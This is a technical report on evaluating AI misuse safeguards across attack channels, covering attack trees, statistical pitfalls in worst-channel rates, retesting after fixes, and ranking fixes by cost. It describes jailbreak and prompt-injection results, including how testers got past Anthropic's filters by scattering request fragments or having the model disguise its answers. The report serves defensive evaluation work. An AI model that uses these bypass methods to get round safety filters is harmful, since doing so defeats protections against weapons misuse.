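Some attacks require several steps, and the four formulas don't show how to combine them. *Attack Trees*, a magazine article by Schneier (1999), describes a method for doing this. An analyst splits the attacker's goal into branches and keeps splitting them until every item is simple enough to price. The analyst then takes the cost of the cheapest branch where the branches are alternatives, and adds the costs together where the attacker has to complete all of them.

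In Schneier's example of a safe, the cheapest way to open it without special equipment is to bribe someone who knows the combination, for $20,000. If the owner pays that person more, so that a bribe would cost $80,000, the cost of the cheapest attack rises only to $60,000, because the attacker can threaten the person instead.

A small tree for an AI model, with invented prices, might contain three alternatives:

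- search for a working single prompt, $300;
- search for a working conversation, $120;
- use the fine-tuning service, which requires both an eligible account ($400) and a training run ($50), $450 in total.

The price of the goal is min($300, $120, $450) = $120. If the developer hardens conversations until that search costs $1,000, the price rises to $300. But an attacker who already has an eligible account pays only $50 for the training run, before and after the fix. Schneier therefore advises analysts to combine the tree with knowledge of the attackers, including their skill, money, access and willingness to take risks. The developer should calculate one price for attackers with an eligible account and another for everyone else.

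Adding up the costs of the steps assumes that each step works the first time. If half of all training runs fail, and the attacker loses the account with each failure, the fine-tuning route costs an average of ($400 + $50) ÷ 0.5 = $900.

Kordy, Mauw and Schweitzer (2012), in *Quantitative Questions on Attack–Defense Trees*, study a version of the method in which the tree also contains the defender's countermeasures. They show that a question such as "What are the costs?" cannot be answered until the analyst specifies whose costs are meant and whether to take the minimum, average or maximum. They also warn that working upwards from the branches gives the wrong probability when actions depend on each other.

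Treating routes as independent overstates the attacker's chance of success when the routes share a step. Suppose two routes need the same stolen account. The attacker has a 50% chance of getting it, and each route then works 40% of the time, independently of the other. Each route has a 20% chance overall, so treating them as independent gives a 1 − 0.8² = 36% chance that at least one works. The actual chance is 0.5 × (1 − 0.6²) = 32%, because both routes fail without the account. The error is small here, but it grows with the number of routes that rely on the same step. Evaluators should look for shared steps before multiplying probabilities, and a shared step is often a good place for a safeguard.

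### Attackers who can't or won't use the weakest channel

The worst-channel rate has an obvious weakness as an estimate of harm, which is that many attackers may never use the worst channel. Suppose everyone starts with the 2% channel, and after the developer hardens it, 60% of attackers stay and 40% move to the 30% channel. The expected success rate is

(0.60 × 2%) + (0.40 × 30%) = 13.2%,

less than half the worst-channel rate. With a share *m* moving, the rate is 2% + (28% × *m*), which runs from 2% if nobody moves to 30% if everyone does. An evaluator should publish that range beside the 13.2%.

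More generally, the weighted rate multiplies the share of attackers using each channel by that channel's success rate and adds the results. This average is weighted by attackers' choice of channel rather than by the number of channels the testers included. It can still mislead if the attackers who change channels are more or less skilled than the testers, because the 30% would then be wrong for them.

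Lack of access is easier to handle than lack of interest, because evaluators can usually check who has access. In the example, if only approved businesses can reach the 30% channel, the worst-channel rate is 5% for a member of the public and 30% for an approved business. The evaluation should report both figures, because a blended rate would understate the risk from businesses and overstate the risk from the public.

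When a single success would be a disaster, the weighted rate is the wrong figure. If six attackers use the 2% channel and four use the 30% channel, each with one goal, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (0.98⁶ × 0.70⁴) ≈ 79%, assuming their results are independent. A developer worried about biological weapons should therefore focus mainly on what the most capable attacker with access could do, while one worried about spam can reasonably use the weighted rate.

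### Combining time and determination

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) weights attackers by how much effort they would make. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. This one defines the attacker as a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. Testers measure how long it takes to get past the safeguards, and experts estimate how long novices would be willing to spend on a harmful project.

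This simplified example, with invented numbers, combines the two estimates. Suppose a project takes 200 hours with an unprotected model, and 30 people would spend that long on it. If safeguards add 100 hours and only 10 people would spend 300, the safeguards cut the number of people who would finish the project from 30 to 10. But if a second channel adds only 20 hours, and 26 people would spend 220, the number falls only to 26. This is because attackers can choose the quickest channel, just as they can choose the cheapest one when money is the limit.

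Clymer and colleagues also subtract the risk that would exist without the model, since some people would carry out the project anyway. If 8 people in this example would do so, the protected model adds 2 more when only the slow channel exists and 18 more when the quick one is open.

Their test needs less combining than the other methods because testers can attempt the requests in any order and send the model any input they like. Someone who fails with single prompts can move on to conversations, so the time recorded already reflects the choice of channel. The result is closer to what an adaptive attacker would achieve than any figure calculated from separate scores. The developer still needs those scores, though, because testers who find one easy channel have no reason to explore the others, and their results show little about which weaknesses would remain after that channel is fixed. The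 test also covers only the developer's hosted service, not downloaded weights.

Testing every safeguard at once can be impractical because testers whose accounts keep getting banned spend their time opening new ones. Clymer and colleagues switch off the bans, tell testers when they would have received one, and add a time penalty to their score for each. A separate team sets the penalty by measuring how long it takes to get a new account. If a tester needs 10 hours and would have received four bans, and each new account takes 3 hours, the recorded time is 10 + (4 × 3) = 22 hours.

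The experts' estimates of how determined attackers are form the weakest part of the method, because there is little evidence to base them on. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that testers can measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous ability, but that more research is needed to relate this difficulty to overall risk. Real attackers may also try harder than paid testers. To compensate, the paper recommends giving testers advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or looser filter settings. Evaluators should state any such advantage, since a 30% success rate with loosened filters could correspond to a much lower rate in normal use.

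### How noise raises the worst-channel rate

Every measured rate contains chance variation, and taking the highest tends to select a channel where chance favoured the attacker. Suppose ten channels all have a true success rate of 5%, and testers make 50 independent attempts through each. Each channel averages 2.5 successes, but the highest count among the ten averages about five, so the worst-channel rate averages about 10%, twice the true value.

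The error grows with the number of channels tested. With three such channels instead of ten, the worst-channel rate averages about 7.6%. A developer who tests more channels will therefore appear to have a less safe model than one who tests fewer, even when their models are identical. More attempts per channel reduce the error. With 500 attempts through each of the ten channels, the worst-channel rate averages about 6.5%.

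A better remedy is to use the first set of attempts only to find the channel with the highest rate, then test that channel again with new attempts and publish the new result. In the example, the new result would average 5%. If the true rates differ, the first set may pick the wrong channel, and the new result could then be too low. Testers can reduce this risk by retesting the two or three channels with the highest rates.

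The worst-channel rate also depends on when testers take the maximum. Sakib and colleagues placed the same hostile text in tool outputs and tool descriptions. Across all four groups of tasks, attacks on Qwen3-32B succeeded 45.4% of the time through outputs and 44.6% through descriptions, so the worst-channel rate is 45.4%. Sakib and colleagues instead took the higher rate within each group and averaged the four results, which gives about 51.2%.

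The higher figure is right for an attacker who knows which location works better for each kind of task. But success rates for smaller groups of tasks are also noisier. On the banking tasks, attacks succeeded 59.0% of the time through descriptions and 49.3% through outputs, with 144 attempts each, a difference that chance could produce. Chance could not plausibly produce the largest gap in the study, 92 points for GPT-4.1 on the Slack tasks, even with only 25 attempts through each location.

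The choice of summary also affected comparisons between models. When Sakib and colleagues replaced the rate for tool outputs with the higher of the two rates, 15 of the 78 model pairs changed order. A buyer should therefore check that two models were scored with the same formula, the same channels and a similar number of attempts before comparing their worst-channel rates.

### Channels that nobody tested

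Testing an additional channel can raise the worst-channel rate and the any-channel rate but never lower them, so both are lower bounds on the success rate of an attacker who can use every channel. If the example model also accepts images, and 45% of attacks through images would succeed, the true worst-channel rate for attackers who can send images is 45%, not the published 30%. The measured price of the cheapest attack is an upper bound, because an untested channel could offer a cheaper one.

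Testing a channel only a few times is little better than not testing it. Zero successes in ten attempts isn't enough evidence that a channel is stronger than one with a well-measured attack success rate of 5%.

No formula can correct for a missing channel, but a better search makes it less likely that a channel is missed. Schneier recommends asking other people to add what the first analyst missed to the attack tree, over several months if necessary. In the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, testers keep looking for weaknesses after release and draw on social media and black markets, as real users would. Developers can also pay outsiders for reports of attacks that work.

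Evaluators can limit their claim to what they tested. For example, others can check, and possibly refute, the claim that "at most 5% of attacks succeed when someone with a free account sends text." The broader claim that "the model resists 95% of attacks" also covers channels that may not have been tested.

Most tests also leave out some safeguards outside the model. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, notes that current evaluations focus on the model and leave gaps in assessing access controls and monitoring after release. Leaving out these safeguards can make a hosted model look less secure than it is, while leaving out an attack channel makes it look more secure. The two errors won't necessarily cancel out, so evaluators should list them separately.

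### What a report should state

The UK's AI Security Institute sets out five steps for developers in *Principles for safeguard evaluation*:

1. State what the safeguards must achieve, against which attackers and under what assumptions.
2. Describe the safeguards, including those that control access and those that keep the others effective over time.
3. Gather evidence that they work, with outsiders either collecting or assessing it.
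4. Plan regular reassessments.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and share the reasoning with outside reviewers.

The next table lists what a report on several channels should contain and the step each item supports. Items marked "addition" go beyond the five steps, which don't specify how to combine results from different channels.

| What to state | Step |
|---|---|
| The attacker's goals, skill, budget and access | 1 |
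| The highest acceptable rate or lowest acceptable price, set before testing | 1 |
| The exact product tested and the safeguards switched on | 2 |
| Every channel available to each type of attacker, including untested ones and why testers left them out | Addition |
| For each channel, the attempts, successes, confidence interval, attack budget, judge and threshold for success | 3 |
| The number of goals achieved through each channel alone and through several | Addition |
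| The worst-channel rate after retesting, the any-channel rate and the cheapest price, with their formulas | Addition |
| Any assumed share of attackers who move, and the result across its plausible range | 1, as an assumption |
| The share of legitimate requests that the safeguards block | Addition |
| The test date and the events that will trigger a new test | 4 |
| Who ran and reviewed the tests, and any commercial interest they have | 3 and 5 |

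GovAI also recommends publishing how often safeguards block harmless requests. Readers need this figure because a model that refuses everything would have a perfect worst-channel rate. GovAI recommends a separate assessment for each major form in which a company offers a model, since the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms. A worst-channel rate for a chat website is weak evidence of the rate for a programming interface that lets customers write the system prompt.

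The AI Security Institute's guidance covers users who try to get help with harmful tasks. In a prompt injection, the user is the victim, and the attacker is someone who can write to the pages, emails or tools that the agent reads. An evaluator of an agent therefore has to describe this attacker in the guidance's first step, but the other steps need little change.

A public report that names the weakest channel also shows attackers which one to target. The Institute suggests sharing the full reasoning with relevant outsiders and publishing a version that may leave out sensitive details. A developer could give reviewers the rate for every channel and publish only the combined figures until it has fixed the weakest channel. The public version should still list untested channels so that readers can tell what the combined figures cover, unless naming a channel would reveal a specific weakness.

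For the example model, the main result might read: "We tried 100 goals through three channels. The highest success rate for any one channel was 30%, and 33 goals succeeded through at least one channel. For people without a business account, who can't use the weakest channel, the highest rate was 5%. We did not test images or fine-tuning." A buyer could use this summary to decide whether the model is safe enough for a particular product, but could not decide that from the 12.3% average alone.

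## Retesting after a fix and choosing what to fix next

After hardening a channel, a developer needs to know whether the fix works, whether it changed anything on other channels, and whether an attacker who knows about it can bypass it. Rerunning the attacks that prompted the fix answers only the first question.

### A retest in five steps

1. Before the fix, save the attacks for every channel, along with the goals, the judge, the settings and a working copy of the old version.
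2. After the fix, run all the saved attacks on every channel against both versions.
3. Tell testers what changed, and give them a set budget to write new attacks on the hardened channel and on the others. Run these against both versions too.
4. Send both versions the same harmless requests and count the refusals.
5. Add the new attacks that worked to the saved set, but keep some of them away from the people who train the model.

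Rerunning the saved attacks on the hardened channel shows whether the fix works and whether a later update has broken it. Rerunning them on the other channels shows whether any were accidentally weakened, or whether the fix helped more widely than expected. New attacks show whether the fix stops a method or only the wording that testers used. These tests don't measure how many real attackers switch channels, which requires usage records.

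A fixed set of attacks overstates progress partly because testers build it from attacks that worked on the old version. Suppose 1,000 attacks each have a 20% chance of working on any run, and the old and new versions are equally safe. Testers run the attacks on the old version and save the roughly 200 that work. About 40 of those work on the new version, so the attack success rate seems to have fallen from 100% to 20%. Rerunning the saved attacks on the old version would also give about 20%, which is why step 2 includes that rerun.

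The rerun can't correct for attacks designed around the old version's particular weaknesses. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's published account of the model's safety tests, acknowledges this problem in its fixed jailbreak test. Automated attackers wrote the test's prompts to beat earlier GPT models, so those models were bound to do worse on it.

Developers also train against the attacks they know. Timm and colleagues adapted most of their jailbreaks instead of copying published prompts, because they expected providers to have patched the exact wording of well-known attacks. The underlying technique often still works in a new form. To check for this, OpenAI generated half the prompts in its fixed test with an attacker that had supplied no training data for Astra. It also reran jailbreaks from earlier test periods and ran new rounds of automated attacks.

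Rerunning saved attacks mostly takes computing time, so testers can spend most of their time on new ones. Automated attackers can also help find new attacks. In OpenAI's test against GPT-5.1, its automated attacker GPT-Red found a working prompt injection in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. Anthropic used an automated attacker to compare two versions of its browser extension. The attacker tried and combined many known techniques against each version, so it could adapt to the newer one instead of replaying attacks that had beaten the older one.

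### What Constitutional Classifiers stopped and what got through

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are filters meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model writes their training examples from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden subjects. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a first version with two filters. One read the user's prompt, and the other read the answer as the model produced it and could cut it off partway.

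Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered bounties of up to $15,000. About 183 actively participated, spending an estimated 3,000 hours or more in total. They tried to find a single jailbreak that would get answers to ten questions. None of the 113 reports described a jailbreak that did this, even at half the detail an unprotected model would give. The successful attacks did not include familiar jailbreaks that don't hide the harmful aim.

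Some participants did better by rewording a request until it looked innocent, and others by asking for very long answers, which earned points from the automated grader because of their length. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the weakest component was the grading, not the filters. One apparent universal jailbreak was a software fault that let up to 128 tokens through after the filter had raised an alarm. Retesting the filter alone would have missed this fault, so testers should attack the product as customers receive it.

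The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. Sharma and colleagues then built less burdensome filters for chemical weapons, which added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate and 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model. The model refused more than 95% of a set of prepared jailbreaks with these filters, compared with 14% without them. But the bounty hunters had attacked the prototype, so the evidence that the filters resist determined people comes from a different system than the evidence of low overhead.

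In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) retested the two-filter design with new attacks and found two broad kinds that got past it. In one, the attacker scattered pieces of the request through harmless material, so the prompt filter had nothing obvious to block. In the other, the attacker had the model disguise its answer. Sometimes the disguised answer made no sense without the prompt, which the answer filter never saw.

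These attacks made the model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a hard science test fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack that combined both tricks, and to 32.3% under another. But the large difference between the two suggests that a patient attacker could find a version that reduces accuracy less.

Anthropic replaced the two filters with one that reads the answer together with the conversation. This took more compute, so Anthropic then added a smaller filter in front that passed on only suspicious exchanges. The final version instead screens exchanges with a check on the protected model's internal activity, which takes very little compute. Testers attacked each system to find high-risk jailbreaks, meaning those that worked on more than five of eight questions.

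| System | High-risk jailbreaks found | Attempts | Computing cost (two filters = 100) | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate filters | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One filter for the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small filter, then full filter | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Internal check, then full filter | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The rate of discovery fell by about half with the single filter and by almost three quarters with the final version, but the counts are small. If the first two systems were equally easy to break per attempt, the single filter would still have two or fewer of the 15 jailbreaks about a quarter of the time by chance. The same calculation for the final version gives about 15%. The systems also protected different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the questions and bounties between rounds.

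Results also depend on who is attacking. In the bounty programme, nobody found a jailbreak that made the third system answer all eight questions in detail, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and a great deal of effort.

The case for the redesign therefore depends more on how it works than on these counts. Its filter sees both halves of an exchange, which removes the blind spot that both kinds of attack relied on. The counts pool every kind of jailbreak, so they can't show how much less often those two kinds now succeed. Running saved copies of the original attacks against all four systems would have measured this directly.

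The savings in computation are much clearer than the reduction in refusals, which is real but only about a third in a like-for-like comparison. When Cunningham and colleagues set up the two-filter design themselves, it refused 0.073% of traffic, compared with their refusal rate of 0.05%. They also contrast this rate with the 0.38% from 2025, but that overstates the improvement because the 2025 filters had different settings and covered a different range of subjects.

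### New versions that improved in one place

FAR.AI ran the same jailbreaks on Grok 4.3 and, two weeks later, on Grok 4.5. Of the 500 attacks its expert built, ten were universal jailbreaks in biology against Grok 4.3 and none were against Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Timm and colleagues found about as many universal jailbreaks against Grok 4.5 as against Grok 4.3, or more. The random attacks produced more universal jailbreaks overall against Grok 4.5.

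The fall from ten to zero may overstate the change in biology, because all ten attacks could have scored just above FAR.AI's 75% threshold before the fix and just below it afterward. Publishing each attack's success rate on both versions would show whether this happened.

Retesting with the same jailbreaks can't show whether Claude Fable 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, because neither had a universal jailbreak. When both versions score zero on a retest, testers need harder attacks to compare them.

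A second comparison covers more kinds of harm. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tested Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 on 7,826 harmful requests, using two attack methods on all three models. In tree search, an attacking model tries several rewordings, reads the replies and develops the most promising ones. In persuasion, it rewrites the request once, without feedback. Franco counted an attack as a success if at least four of five judge models agreed.

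Across both methods, the success rate fell from 5.76% for Opus 4.8 to 2.72% for Fable 5, then rose to 8.19% for Fable 5.1. The table shows the change from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 in four of the ten categories.

| Category | Tree search | Persuasion | Both methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child safety | 10.2% → 5.5% | 0.1% → 4.6% | 5.2% → 5.0% |
| Criminal and economic | 2.9% → 11.3% | 0.5% → 15.7% | 1.7% → 13.5% |
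| Ethical and social | 8.2% → 13.9% | 0.6% → 11.3% | 4.4% → 12.6% |
| Cybersecurity | 0.6% → 1.1% | 0.0% → 1.2% | 0.3% → 1.2% |

Child-safety failures across tree search and persuasion barely changed in total, going from 77 to 75. The failure rate under tree search fell from 10.17% to 5.49%, but successes through persuasion rose from 1 to 34. Franco takes the fall under tree search as evidence that targeted repairs work. A deliberate repair is plausible, because Anthropic had said when it released Fable 5 that it was working on remaining problems, some of them in child safety, for later models. But a developer who retested child safety with tree search alone would have reported that failures had nearly halved and missed the rise under persuasion.

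Part of the rise may come from the test, because Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1 than against the other two. Franco argues that a stronger attacker would have raised the results of both methods about equally, and that this did not happen. But a stronger attacker might not help both methods equally, because persuasion depends entirely on how well the attacker writes a single message, while tree search gives a weak writer several chances. Running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would settle this, but nobody has done so.

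Fable 5.1 also replied to more of the attacks, 76.4% compared with 56.1% for Fable 5. Among attacks that got a reply, tree search succeeded 12.1% of the time against Fable 5.1 and 9.7% against Fable 5, so much of the gap in overall tree search success came from Fable 5 not replying. For persuasion, the rates were 9.5% against Fable 5.1 and 0.7% against Fable 5, and missing replies explain almost none of the difference. An attacker who gets no reply has still failed, so the overall rates remain the right measure of protection. The harmless requests in step 4 would show whether Fable 5 failed to reply to honest users just as often.

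Most of these changes concern the attacker's goal, not the channel. Someone who wants a biological weapon gains nothing from a jailbreak that works only for hacking. The results also don't show that better protection in one category caused worse protection in another, because each release changed many things at once. To test that, a developer would have to train two versions of a model that differed only in the fix.

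### Prompt injection in successive system cards

Anthropic and OpenAI publish prompt injection results with each major model, often separately for coding agents, browsers and other settings. The table pairs results from the same test, or at least the same system card. VentureBeat reported the browser figures, Digital Applied (2026) reported the coding figures, and The Decoder reported Claude's results on Gray Swan's test, all citing Anthropic's system cards. The results for GPT-5.6 Sol on OpenAI's own tests come from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, and the rest come from OpenAI.

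| Test | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Browser, safeguards off | Sonnet 4.6: 50.7% | Opus 4.8: 31.5% |
| Coding, adaptive attacker | Opus 4.8: 2.09% | Fable 5: 0.41% |
| Gray Swan, up to 15 tries | Opus 4.8: 5.5% | Opus 5: 2.0% |
| Gray Swan, up to 15 tries | GPT-5.6 Sol: 27.0% | GPT-6 Astra: 8.5% |
| OpenAI, attack in material the agent reads | GPT-5.6 Sol: 3.77% | GPT-6 Astra: 0.21% |
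| OpenAI, attack in the user's own message | GPT-5.6 Sol: 0.05% | GPT-6 Astra: 0.01% |

Every rate fell, so these pairs show no sign that improving protection in one setting weakened it in another. The size of the drop depends on the test. On OpenAI's own test of material the agent reads, Astra's rate is one eighteenth of Sol's. On Gray Swan's test, the rates over 15 tries correspond to about 2.1% per try for Sol and 0.6% for Astra, less than a third of Sol's rate, if all tries had the same independent chance of success. OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red and also uses it for the in-house test, which probably explains part of the difference between the two tests. Gray Swan's figure is the better guide to an unfamiliar attacker, though its attacks come from contests held before Astra's release, so they were not designed to beat Astra's defences.

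Figures from different cards can't safely be compared. Saban cited an Anthropic browser test in which attacks on Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 1.29% of the time, but the card for Opus 4.8 gives 50.7% for Sonnet 4.6 with safeguards off. The attacks, the safeguards or the way of counting must have differed. The newer card shows an improvement, but comparing its 31.5% for Opus 4.8 with the old 1.29% would suggest that Anthropic's models had become far worse.

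Safeguards outside the model also do more in some settings than in others. For Opus 4.8 in a browser, they cut the attack success rate from 31.5% to 0.5%. VentureBeat reported a much weaker effect for the older Opus 4.6 operating a computer through the screen, where after 200 tries attackers had got through 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a coding environment, none of 200 attempts on that model succeeded even without safeguards. The number of tries explains some of the contrast between the browser and the screen, but a company that deploys one model in all these settings has to retest each of them.

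Some tests are no longer informative. Attacks on Opus 5 in a browser failed in all 129 scenarios, and so did attacks on Opus 4.8 with safeguards on and its reasoning mode off. The true success rate in each case could still be as high as about 2.3%, and only harder attacks could now distinguish the two models.

OpenAI retired two older tests with Astra because recent models had nearly perfect scores on them. One covered connectors to outside services, and the other covered search and function calling. NeuralTrust, a security company, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1.000 on connectors but only 0.910 on function calling at its release. If the function-calling score comes from the retired test, attacks were still succeeding about 9% of the time a few months before Astra. A developer who retires a test should publish the new model's final score on it and keep a sample of the old attacks in the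 retest, in case a later version fails them again.

The card for Claude Mythos 5.1 comes closest to reporting a mixed result by channel. Anthropic found that the model handled harmful single-turn requests somewhat worse than recent Claude models, but did about as well as Mythos 5 in multi-turn conversations. On claude.ai, safety instructions in the system prompt improved both results, but customers who write their own system prompt may not get that benefit.

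A model hardened against attacks through one channel can remain vulnerable through another. In *David vs. Goliath*, an attacker that could only talk to the model succeeded 39.2% of the time against an 8-billion-parameter model trained specifically to resist prompt injection.

### A rule for the next fix

Once the retest has updated the scores, the developer can rank the possible fixes by

priority = fall in combined risk ÷ (cost of building and running the fix + value of the usefulness lost).

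Combined risk is the overall figure the developer chose before testing. In this invented example, it is the number of successful attacks a month. Each month, 600 attackers use single prompts, 300 use conversations and 100 use encoded text, and each attacker has one goal. Their success rates are 10%, 30% and 25%, which gives 60 + 90 + 25 = 175 successes.

The developer has three options:

- A patch for conversations cuts their success rate to 5%. It costs $20,000 a month and wrongly blocks 5,000 harmless requests.
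- A patch for encoded text also cuts that rate to 5%, costs $8,000 and blocks 1,000.
- A shared filter that reads the whole exchange brings all three rates to 8%, costs $30,000 and blocks 4,000.

If the developer values each blocked request at $2, the total costs are $30,000, $10,000 and $38,000. Attackers who leave a patched channel go to the weakest unpatched channel. The table shows how many successful attacks each choice prevents per month, depending on how many attackers leave.

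| Fix | Total cost | Nobody moves | 40% move | Everyone moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation patch | $30,000 | 75 | 51 | 15 |
| Encoded-text patch | $10,000 | 20 | 10 | −5 |
| Both patches | $40,000 | 95 | 87 | 75 |
| Shared filter | $38,000 | 95 | 95 | 95 |

If no attackers switch channels, the conversation patch and the shared filter each prevent 25 successful attacks per $10,000. If 40% switch, the conversation patch prevents only 17, while the filter still prevents 25. The encoded-text patch can do harm on its own, because attackers move to conversations, where they succeed more often.

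The order of the fixes also matters. With 40% moving, the encoded-text patch prevents only 10 successes if the developer installs it first. If the developer installs it after the conversation patch, it prevents another 36 for the same $10,000, because it also catches the attackers who had moved to encoded text. Ranking the patches only once would undervalue the cheap encoded-text patch, so the developer should recalculate after every fix and consider combinations as well as single fixes.

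The cost of lost usefulness often determines which fix ranks first. If the shared filter blocked 20,000 harmless requests instead of 4,000, its total cost would be $70,000 and it would prevent fewer than 14 successes per $10,000, well behind the two patches together. Lost usefulness also counts against the tool filter in Sakib and colleagues' test, which stopped every attack but left the agent able to complete far fewer tasks. It rules out the first Constitutional Classifiers prototype as a product, however well the prototype resisted the bounty hunters. The $2 figure is a judgement about what a refusal costs a customer, so the developer should check whether the ranking stays the same at $1 or $5.

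For attacks that could kill many people, the developer should first set a limit on the risk it will accept, then use the rule to find the cheapest way to get below that limit. The limit is needed because a fix with an excellent ratio may still leave the risk far too high.

### When one shared safeguard is better

In the example, the shared filter prevents the same number of successful attacks whether or not attackers move, because it leaves every channel equally hard to attack. It also blocks fewer harmless requests than the two patches together. If 40% of attackers move, the filter remains the better choice until its total cost reaches about $43,700, which corresponds to about 6,800 blocked requests. If all attackers move, that limit rises to about $50,700. So the more easily attackers can change channel, the more a developer should be willing to pay for a safeguard that covers every channel.

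A shared safeguard works best when the weaknesses have a common cause. Anthropic could have trained one of its old filters to recognise scattered requests and the other to recognise disguised answers. But both weaknesses arose because each filter checked only half of the exchange, and a single filter that checked all of it addressed both. Separate patches are better when the causes differ. For example, checking the whole conversation would do nothing about a fine-tuning service that accepts harmful training data.

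The drawback of a shared filter is that an attack that beats it may work through every channel it protects. A second safeguard reduces this risk only if it makes different mistakes. When Cunningham and colleagues compared their filters on about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts, two filters built from separate language models tended to misjudge the same exchanges. The check on the protected model's internal activity agreed with them less, and combining it with one of those filters stopped more attacks than combining the two filters, and used less compute. A developer choosing a second layer should therefore run the saved attacks against each candidate and pick the one that catches the most attacks the existing filter misses, even if another candidate scores better on its own.
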